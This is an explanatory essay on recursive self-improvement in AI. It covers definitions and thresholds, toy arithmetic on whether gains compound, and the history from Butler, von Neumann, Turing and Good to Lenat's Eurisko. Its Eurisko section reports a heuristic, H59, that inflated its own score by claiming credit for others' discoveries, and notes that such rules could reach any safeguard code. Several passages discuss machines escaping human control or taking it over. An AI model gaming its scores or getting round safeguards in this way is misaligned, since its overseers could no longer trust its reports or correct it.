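# Recursive self-improvement as a threshold: when AI begins to change the process that makes it

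## What recursive self-improvement is and which thresholds it could cross

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve how AI systems are made, and each improvement adds to the ability to make further ones. The mathematician I. J. Good stated the idea in its best-known form in 1965, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the name in the 2000s. The subject belonged mostly to theorists until AI companies began handing parts of their own research and programming to their models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase.

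Writers disagree about how much has to happen before a process counts as recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote that everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how models get better. Some people use the term for any such feedback, however weak. Others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic keeps it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one of the two researchers, the economist Tom Cunningham, had already reviewed the literature since Good and found that other writers never adopted most of the terms people coined for these ideas. Because usage varies so much, it helps to define the process broadly and then ask separately how far it has gone.

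### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Building one starts with compute, the computing power used to train and run models and to test research ideas. Laboratories get it by buying or renting specialised chips in data centres. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AI already helps to design chips. But factories still have to make them, and better designers can speed up manufacturing only so far.

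AI can also help produce the data that models are trained on. In pretraining, a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other material, typically by predicting what follows. In post-training, it practises particular kinds of task. One common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives an example of where such problems come from. A company hires a specialist in cross-border leveraged buyouts to build a simulated office, with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and sells it to laboratories for their models to train in. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could take over some of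 this work, including interviewing the specialist. Models also produce data directly. A model often gives a better answer when it spends longer on a problem, and a laboratory can train the next model on the better answers.

Engineers write the training code, which specifies the architecture (the layout of the network) and the settings that govern learning, and spreads the calculation over many chips. Programs have searched for good architectures and settings for years, and language models now write much of the code.

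Researchers don't know beforehand which changes will help, so they run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A successful experiment yields algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give more capability from the same compute. Anthropic calls such a gain a "compute multiplier". In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in November 2026, the company explains that a fourfold multiplier lets 25 units of compute train a model that used to need 100. AI can propose the changes, run the experiments and interpret the results.

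Laboratory staff then test the model's abilities and behaviour, and AI can help by writing test questions, grading answers and looking for faults. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged. Genewein and colleagues regard evaluation as one of the most likely practical barriers to RSI, because a loop that produces changes faster than anyone can tell which are improvements may stall or make things worse.

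All of these steps involve decisions about which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. In June 2026 Anthropic said humans were still better at this research judgement, "for now". Whether they stay better matters a good deal, because speeding up one part of a project may achieve little if another part takes as long as before. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to write code faster than the staff could review it.

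### Better at a task, better at improving

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that researchers use "self-improvement" for a model that revises its own answer, a model that trains on its own output, an agent that rewrites its own code and a system that carries out AI research. Much of this makes a system better at a task. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, while its training method stayed as its designers had written it. As it got stronger, it produced better games to learn from, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as an example of recursive improvement through data. But skill at board games doesn't help build the next AI system.

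Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a system to get better at improving itself, not just at performing tasks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this definition to Yudkowsky. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to current agents that run whole research projects, which can make model training cheaper without making the research itself more efficient. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that the system must revise the mechanisms that propose, evaluate and select changes, and that later generations must keep and use the revised mechanisms.

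*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers the most usable test. A system shows "recursive gain" when it helps build a successor that is more efficient at making further improvements, meaning that the successor needs less work for the next step of similar size or gets further with the same resources. For RSI, such gains have to continue across a sequence of systems. A model fails this test if it beats its predecessor on every evaluation but needs just as much work to produce the next gain of the same size. Faster progress isn't enough to pass either, because progress can accelerate while each improvement takes more work than the last, if enough contributors work in parallel and share what they find.

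An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability caused by RSI. It is only a possible outcome of the loop, which could run for decades without producing one. Cunningham and colleagues define it more narrowly, as capability going to infinity in finite time. According to Good, an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The models of Cunningham and colleagues show how it might not, because new ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds back the whole process. Nathan Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a sudden surge.

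Superintelligence is a level of ability. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligent system as one more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. They see four routes to it from human-level AI: more compute and data, a new technical paradigm, large collectives of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. Developers could therefore reach superintelligence with little help from RSI, and RSI could also stop producing gains well before superintelligence.

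### What the "self" is

In its oldest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means a single program improving itself. Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls that in 2008 Yudkowsky meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and objects to using the same name for automated AI research. The objection has merit, because a present-day language model consists of billions of numbers set by training and has no special insight into them. When it does AI research, it works from the outside, much as a human researcher would. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the old sense "hard" RSI, where a system produces a more efficient version of itself with the same memories and goals. In "easy" RSI, AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI systems, which are not guaranteed to share the goals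 of the systems that made them.

Most current discussion is about the easy kind of recursive self-improvement, in which the "self" is a series of models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compares it to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head with no outside technology.

Mikhail Burtsev (2026) draws an even wider boundary in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treating RSI as a property of an entire research system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computing infrastructure and the procedures for testing new models. In his model, improvements that pass between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is.

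Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of self-improvement by analogy with human evolution. AI systems can produce better code and designs for their successors, which is like genetic change. They can leave behind data, tools and proofs that save later systems effort, as human culture does. Groups of agents can also divide labour, as humans do, and put the resources they save into further specialisation. Humans became more capable mainly through culture and the division of labour because their genes change slowly, whereas AI developers can edit a system's code and design directly.

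In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the word "self" and asks what it refers to. Any improvement loop needs a signal that separates better from worse, and Salvaggio draws on the survey of the literature to say that this signal stands in for human judgement. The self-improvement is then only as good as the substitute someone chose for a particular task. On this view, the word "self" hides the people who chose the task, wrote the checker and decided what would count as success. In *Behind the Curtain*, Yifan Miller (2026) describes how engineers' work is similarly hidden in robotics. Engineers spent months on a robot that kept failing to take the cap off a bottle, and the night it succeeded became one second of a demonstration video.

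Genewein and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "self" "in a purely structural way", meaning that the process refers to itself because AI is both its input and its output. They would also accept the name "recursive auto-improvement". This answers the complaint about the word, but Salvaggio's practical point still holds. A process can be recursive in this structural sense with people at every stage, so knowing that a laboratory has RSI in this sense doesn't tell us how much of the work its staff still do.

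### The argument and its thresholds

The case for taking RSI seriously has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People make AI systems by intellectual work.
2. AI systems can come to do that work.
3. The results feed back into AI's ability to do it.
4. The gains compound.
5. Therefore the lineage, the succession of minds and machines in which earlier generations make later ones, begins to transform itself.

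The first premise is true but incomplete, since AI development also requires chips, electricity and time. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments. This matters most for premise 4, because extra intellectual work may bring diminishing returns when compute is scarce.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has at least four thresholds, though people often speak of "reaching RSI" as if there were only one. These thresholds test different parts of the argument.

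| Threshold | What has to happen | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | AI does a substantial part of the work of building AI | Premise 2, that AI can do the work |
| Acceleration | AI's contribution makes AI progress measurably faster, for example twice as fast | Premise 3, that the results feed back |
| Self-sustaining | Each gain in capability brings about a further gain at least as large, without growth in outside inputs | Premise 4, that the gains compound |
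| Autonomy | AI can design and build its successor without humans choosing the directions or judging the results | Premise 2 in full, and the strongest reading of the conclusion |

Participation is the easiest to show but the weakest evidence, because a laboratory can produce a lot of code that never makes a model better. Acceleration shows that the work is improving models, but it is an imperfect test of premise 3. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and the two may advance at different speeds. For example, a model could become much more useful to lawyers without becoming more useful for building its successor.

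The thresholds also don't have to be crossed in the order the table lists them. Cunningham and colleagues stress that full automation of AI research is not enough for a self-sustaining loop, because returns may diminish faster than the automated researchers improve. Conversely, Burtsev points out that a laboratory with many humans can pass gains on efficiently if they test and adopt AI's contributions quickly, while a highly autonomous system whose output keeps failing evaluation passes on very little. So the loop could become self-sustaining while people still choose the research directions. Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading towards something close to this, with efficiency gains compounding while humans set research goals and judge results.

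### Why acceleration does not prove that the loop sustains itself

Simple arithmetic shows how the acceleration threshold differs from the self-sustaining one. Suppose a laboratory makes a discovery that raises AI capability by 10%, and each gain causes a further gain *g* times as large in the next round. For simplicity, all gains are in percentage points of the starting level.

| Case | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
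|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery, *g* = 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Gains add up to 20 |
| One discovery, *g* = 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 12.1 | 13.3 | Total grows without limit |
| A new 10-point discovery every round, *g* = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Each round's gain approaches 20 |

When *g* is below 1, the gains shrink each round, and their total is the first gain divided by 1 − *g*. If the first gain is 10 points and *g* = 0.5, the total is 10 / 0.5 = 20 points, so feedback doubles the value of the discovery. At *g* = 1 every round adds another 10 points, and above 1 each round adds more than the one before.

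The bottom row is useful for interpreting a company's report that AI has sped up its research. In this row, outside effort, such as human ideas or newly bought chips, adds a 10-point discovery every round. Progress rises from 10 points a round towards 20, twice what the outside effort would achieve alone, which meets the acceleration threshold. Yet the loop is no stronger than in the top row, and if the outside discoveries stopped after round 4, the next gains would be about 9.4, 4.7 and 2.3. If outside effort grew every round, progress could keep accelerating indefinitely at *g* = 0.5.

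Burtsev's model contains a more careful version of *g*, a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for the new infections that each case causes. It divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and a loop can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. In the toy example, a first gain of 10 points is followed by a gain of 9 if *g* = 0.9 and 11 if *g* = 1.1, and current measures of AI capability are too rough to reliably tell these apart. Burtsev concludes that the evidence has to come from the strength of feedback across successive development cycles, because the slope of a benchmark chart cannot show whether the loop has passed 1.

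Knowing *g* would not be enough to tell how fast AI would improve, because *g* describes the change per round and rounds can be long or short. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that forecasters have neglected it. At *g* = 1.1, gains take a little over seven rounds to double, which is almost fifteen years if a round lasts two years and a little over seven months if it lasts a month.

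## Machines as descendants: the argument from Butler (1863) to Good (1965)

The idea that machines form a lineage is much older than the computer. In June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He traced all machinery back to the lever, as a naturalist might trace vertebrates to a common ancestor. He thought the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that useless parts in some machines were relics of earlier types.

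In Butler's account, people select machines for their usefulness, much as they breed cattle, and this selection has done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. He still expected people to lose their position. He thought that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. People would probably live comfortably, because machines would still need them for feeding, repair and reproduction. Butler wavered on reproduction, writing that it would "remain always in our hands" and, a few lines later, that machines might develop reproductive organs after all, since people wanted them to and machinery was already helping to make machinery.

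Butler ended his 1863 article by calling for the destruction of every machine, and later reworked the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). His machines improve because people keep improving them. He never suggests that a better machine would be better at designing its successor, so his account of machine descent lacks the feedback that RSI requires.

### Von Neumann's critical size

Living things reproduce, and their descendants have become far more complicated over time, but a machine that makes other machines seems bound to make simpler ones. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a complete plan of it as well as instructions for building it, so complication should fall with each generation.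 By "complication" he meant the ability to do difficult things, though he was willing to count parts as a crude measure.

To resolve the conflict he designed a machine on paper. It floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and artificial muscles. A constructor (A) builds any machine X from a coded description, φ(X), and uses up the description as it goes. A copier (B) turns one description into two. A controller (C) switches the constructor and the copier on and off. Given φ(X), the machine works like this:

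1. The controller has the copier make two copies of φ(X).
2. The controller has the constructor build X, which uses up one copy.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

If X is the whole machine, A + B + C, the result is a second A + B + C carrying its own description, ready to repeat the process. The machine uses the description both as instructions and as text to copy. The description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

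The design also allows for inherited variation. The description can include an extra component D, which the machine builds along with the copy of itself. A random change in the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change in the description of D produces offspring that reproduce normally and pass on the altered D. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that von Neumann wanted to know what evolution by inherited variation requires. He regarded self-replication alone as trivial, since crystals do it.

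Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can make only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, machine-making "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts. This was the subject's first threshold claim. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later formalized the idea, proving that a threshold exists and that in most cases reproductive capability falls from parent to descendant.

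Von Neumann proved less than the word "explosive" suggests. His machine makes a copy exactly as complicated as itself, which refutes the belief that complexity must fall from parent to offspring. Random changes could then produce something more complicated, but he didn't prove that they would keep doing so. He thought "efficiency" needed a clearer definition before anyone could settle whether machines could evolve towards more of it. He also left fuel and energy out of the design. Even a lineage far above his critical size, whose offspring can be as complicated as their parents, might not sustain RSI, because that requires each gain to bring about another at least as large.

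### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that imitates an adult's, and then educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, which relies on random and mostly harmful mutations, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it.

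AI development today follows this pattern fairly closely, since a model acquires most of its abilities in training. An AI system can therefore contribute to its successor by improving either the design of the "child" or its education.

Turing's experimenter was a person, but Turing expected machines to overtake people. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes his 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from 1951, in which Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought people should feel greatly humbled even then.

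The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby thought engineers could already start building machines to solve problems beyond the human intellect. People had used machines much stronger than their own muscles for over a century, and in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that they could likewise amplify their intelligence.

### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the experimenter's role to the machine. In an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he argued that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the machines' handling of it would determine whether it led to utopia or to human extermination, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

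Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how developers might build a machine that could design its successor. They would start with a machine that had only a lizard's potential for intelligence. The next would cost far more and have a human baby's potential, or, if they spent slightly extra, that of the infant Newton. They would train it by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it. Finally they would teach it how it was made and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good used the word "explosive" to mean only that science would advance far faster than ever before, which is a much weaker claim than that capability would become infinite in finite time. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

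The famous version takes only a few sentences of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
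4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's ultraintelligent machine is by definition a better designer than any person, but it doesn't immediately follow that it can design something better than itself. Good also has to assume that, because people designed this machine, a better designer given the same job should have produced a better one. That is plausible, but laboratories of thousands of people design frontier models, and a machine that surpasses "any man" doesn't necessarily surpass a whole laboratory. The laboratory also had chips, money and years of failed experiments to learn from. Finally, a better machine has to be possible. For example,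 no designer can write a stronger noughts and crosses program than one that already plays perfectly.

Good had considered in 1962 whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can grow too large. He thought a ceiling was unlikely, and added that if there was one, it might last only until specially bred human geniuses attacked the problem. An editor's note to the essay raised a different worry, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good AI would take a very long time to make progress on them.

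A better machine also needn't be a better designer. The economical machine of 1962 might do its predecessor's work at a tenth of the price without being able to produce any idea its predecessor couldn't. The lower price can still contribute to self-improvement, since a laboratory could run ten copies for the price of one, but the benefit depends on how well the copies can divide the work.

Even if Good is right that every machine would design a better designer, an explosion need not follow. If each gain is half the previous one, the gains add up to only twice the first. Increasingly long development times can also prevent an explosion. If each generation is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to develop, starting from one year, ten generations take 1,023 years and leave capability at only 2.6 times its starting level.

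"Unquestionably" is therefore the weakest word in Good's argument, which needed each machine to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) discussed the missing quantity as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He proposed that each side in the dispute formalise its return curves and state which possibilities history had already ruled out.

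Good recognised in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, even if it could. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger, so that there would be a single growing machine rather than a line of descendants.

People who repeat Good's argument often drop the proviso about docility. The quotation site organism.earth, for instance, ends the sentence just before it. The proviso is odd because people would have to rely on the machine's cooperation to learn how to control it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge complained in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

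Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this does not refute his argument, which concerns only what would happen once such a machine existed.

### Heredity, variation and selection in AI development

Good expected that ultraintelligent machines would make all later machines. Whether these machines would literally form a lineage depends on what each generation passes to the next, what changes, and what determines which changes survive.

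| | In organisms | In AI development | Who controls it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity | Offspring receive their parents' genes | New models reuse the code, designs, data and sometimes the trained numbers of earlier ones | Laboratory staff decide what to keep; models write much of the code and generate some of the data |
| Variation | Mutation and recombination | Changes to code, settings and training data | Staff and models both propose changes |
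| Selection | Some variants leave more offspring than others | Experiments, evaluations and release decisions, and then customers' choices | Staff set the goals and make the main decisions; automated graders and reviewers do part of the checking |

AI has gained the most control over variation. Selection has changed less since Butler's time, because what survives still depends mostly on its usefulness to people. The autonomy threshold therefore depends heavily on who judges the results. A laboratory could let models write every line of code and still be breeding them, in Butler's sense, if its staff chose which versions to keep.

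Heredity in AI is also less reliable than the word suggests. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, emphasises that a neural network trained on new material can lose what it learned before. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but the store of old examples keeps growing. Copying a model is as easy as copying a file, but a perfect copy adds nothing new to a lineage. Sipper, in *Self-Replication*, reserves the word "reproduction" for an evolutionary process that produces variety.

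The biologist Paul Rainey doubts that present systems have descent in the Darwinian sense, and in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) he describes large language models as having "persistence without descent". The models don't reproduce; developers retrain and update them, and successful changes go straight into the next version. This resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed before Darwin. Under that theory, a blacksmith's children would inherit the strong arms he developed through his work.

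This difference doesn't hinder recursive self-improvement. Later systems need to keep the useful changes that earlier systems made, but they can inherit those changes through retraining as well as through reproduction. Lamarckian inheritance may even be faster, because a system can pass on what it learns without waiting for a lucky mutation. AI systems therefore literally have a "lineage" in the sense of a history of inheritance, but that doesn't mean the whole theory of natural selection applies to them.

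Of the three mechanisms that Genewein and colleagues compare with human evolution, code and designs (the genetic route) determine what a system could become with ideal data and enough compute, while reusable data (the cultural route) determines what it can actually do.

Von Neumann's worry about degeneration also applies to the data route, in which models train on model output. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained naively on their own output, generation after generation, stop improving or even get worse. A possible remedy is to add quality between generations by training the next model on answers improved with extra compute.

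The social route is division of labour among agents. Genewein and colleagues point out that even with all the textbooks of his day, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm, hunt or gather to survive. Adding more agents counts as recursive improvement only if the group reinvests what it saves. At present, groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial, for example when the same general-purpose model has received different instructions. It is therefore unclear whether this route will matter much. The comparison is a good guide to where feedback might occur, but it doesn't show how strong the feedback is.

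### Successors, or parts of a new whole

Butler assumed that humans and machines would remain separate races, one keeping the other. Rainey considers whether they could merge into a single evolving unit, as ancient microbes joined to form the complex cells of animals and plants, and single cells joined to form bodies. Biologists usually study mergers between lineages that were once independent, or between related cells that stay together. Rainey asks whether something a lineage makes for itself could also become part of a new individual.

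Most things that lineages make do not become lineages themselves. A duplicated gene remains part of the organism, and tools and language shape human evolution without having offspring of their own. Products that do become lineages can harm the one that made them. Transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, began as an animal's own cells and became independent lineages that spread from host to host and evolve by natural selection.

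Rainey sees three ways for AI to affect human evolution. Persistent systems that don't reproduce, like today's, could change which human traits succeed. AI systems that reproduce could enter a partnership with humans, as microbes once did with each other. Or children could inherit AI systems derived from the ones their parents used, so that each family passed on a combination of human and machine. Only the last two would create a new individual, because human–AI combinations must vary, reproduce and pass on their traits for selection to act on them.

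Companies might make the change sooner than families. Companies compete and vary, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and decision procedures were in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and recruit new people around it. The market would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that could be copied most reliably, and people would probably keep their jobs insofar as they followed the AI's routines.

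Rainey warns that starting the process would not entitle humans to lead it. In the merger that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which governs the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could likewise become essential but subordinate.

Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and it is more about who would control a combined lineage than how fast AI would improve. A change that depended on inheritance from parent to child would also take many human generations, while developers replace AI models within months or a few years. Still, the analysis points to a possibility missing from Good's account. Good imagined people either left far behind or in control of a docile machine, but people could also remain indispensable to the process without directing it.

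### Do the parts of the loop make a loop?

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman uses biology to argue against this expectation. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that some AI systems already improve parts of the machinery by which they learn. But he argues that improving components under human direction is "a radically different achievement" from establishing a process that sustains itself. He compares the problem to research on the origin of life. After seventy years of work, chemists can make many components of a cell but still can't assemble a living one from simple chemicals, because the processes have to sustain one another without interfering. Klainerman cites the biochemist Anthony Futerman's warning that reactions which succeed in isolation may fail when other compounds are present. In one experiment on the synthesis of lipids,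 the fatty molecules that form cell membranes, adding a single compound sharply reduced the yield.

This is a sound objection to anyone who infers a complete loop from a list of automated tasks. Anthropic's experience is a mild example of the interference Klainerman has in mind, since faster code-writing overloaded the staff who reviewed the code. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because chemists who try to create life start with no living cell, while AI laboratories start with a working development process that includes people. The laboratories can automate one human task at a time while the rest of the process keeps running, and a person can take a task back if the automation fails.

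Klainerman's idea of a self-sustaining process is also stricter than the self-sustaining threshold. He requires a system to keep improving without continuing human intervention, using only computing resources, power and data, which is closer to the autonomy threshold. Gains could compound while people still chose the directions, so his argument largely does not apply to the self-sustaining threshold.

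Klainerman's remaining doubt is whether machines can come up with new ideas. Present systems pursue objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next piece of text or writing faster code, and he asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution. The history of life suggests that nobody has to specify one, since natural selection had no such objective and still produced people who discovered calculus. But it took billions of years and an enormous number of failures, so this gives no reason to expect the same from a laboratory in a few years.

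## Programs that rewrite themselves: Eurisko, seed AI and the Gödel machine (1976–2015)

Good did not explain how a machine would design a better one. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made the first well-known attempts to build something of the kind. His program AM (1976) searched for new mathematical concepts, starting from elementary set theory. It used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next and which results look interesting.

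*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains the heuristics behind AM's best-known results. When some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, AM defines a new concept for the overlap. Some factorisations are pairs, so AM looked at which numbers factored this way and arrived at the primes. Another heuristic restricts an operation to an interesting special case. AM restricted addition to primes, found that the results were the even numbers, and so rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

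AM then ran out of discoveries. It had stored each concept as a short piece of LISP code and made new concepts by altering or combining old ones. LISP suits mathematics so well that a small change to a useful definition often produced another useful one. But once the definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, most changes produced nothing of value. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced the failure to AM's inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. The natural remedy was a program that could work on its own heuristics.

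### Eurisko's rules about rules

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 and described it after six years of work. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program stores a heuristic the same way as any other concept, as a record with labelled slots. The slots include when the heuristic applies, what it does, who or what created it, and a "Worth" between 0 and 1000 that reflects how useful it has been. Because heuristics are concepts and also operate on concepts, they can operate on each other.

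For example, one heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded. A heuristic called H12 had, so Eurisko replaced an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version applied to far more situations but was useful in no more of them than before, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed and tracked their results. One that survived forbids replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, which slightly improved Eurisko's ability to improve itself.

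Eurisko's most famous success was in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the rules, and Eurisko simulated battles between different fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. At the 1981 national tournament, most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko won with 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. It had learned in the first year to favour nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones, and this heuristic helped it design the second fleet.

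Lenat did a good deal of the work himself. Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he reviewed the results, removing bad heuristics and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and Eurisko with 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Eurisko also mostly found loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, which left enough crew to run the ship after the first hit.

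Eurisko did less well in mathematics. After about 500 hours, it had considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. Lenat had also represented Eurisko's control code as concepts so that the program could rewrite it, but every rewrite introduced bugs.

### The rule that took credit for others' discoveries

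One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what was so good about it. He eventually found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the heuristics could access all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that Eurisko had written, but Eurisko happened to delete that one among the first.

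H59 is an early example of a problem for any self-improving system that relies on scores. Eurisko was supposed to favour heuristics that had proved useful, so a heuristic that could inflate its own score would gain influence without being useful. If such a loop compounds, the score may keep rising while the system gets no better at its task.

### Why the gains ran out

Lenat thought the main difficulty was how the program represented its knowledge. When he first let heuristics modify each other, each heuristic was made of large chunks of code, and the results were terrible. Over six years he divided these chunks among more and more specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce good heuristics, but Eurisko needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

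Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a more general explanation, that discovery can continue only if a program can use its new concepts to build further ones. AM's step from set theory to numbers failed this test. AM took that step with a heuristic called CANONIZE, which it used only once. The heuristic converted lists of the same size into identical lists, which Lenat recognised as numbers. But it could detect only a few relationships, all based on simple changes to lists, and its own output had no structure for it to work on.

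Eurisko also needed people to supply many concepts and starting heuristics for every new subject. According to LessWrong's article on the program, this is why Lenat started Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

All these explanations rest on little evidence. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Such studies are now easier. In November 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both programs were in a public archive, and seveno4's *EURISKO* is a version that runs on modern computers.

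### Seed AI

Yudkowsky wrote about "seed AI" from 2001 on. A seed AI is a program just capable enough to begin improving itself, so its designers would not have to write a superintelligence by hand. It resembles Turing's child machine, except that it would redesign itself as well as learn.

The idea of recursive self-improvement depends on Yudkowsky's distinction between getting better at a task and getting better at improving. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky used "non-recursive optimization" for a system in which one component improves another. For example, a program might tune a chess engine's settings for years without getting better at tuning.

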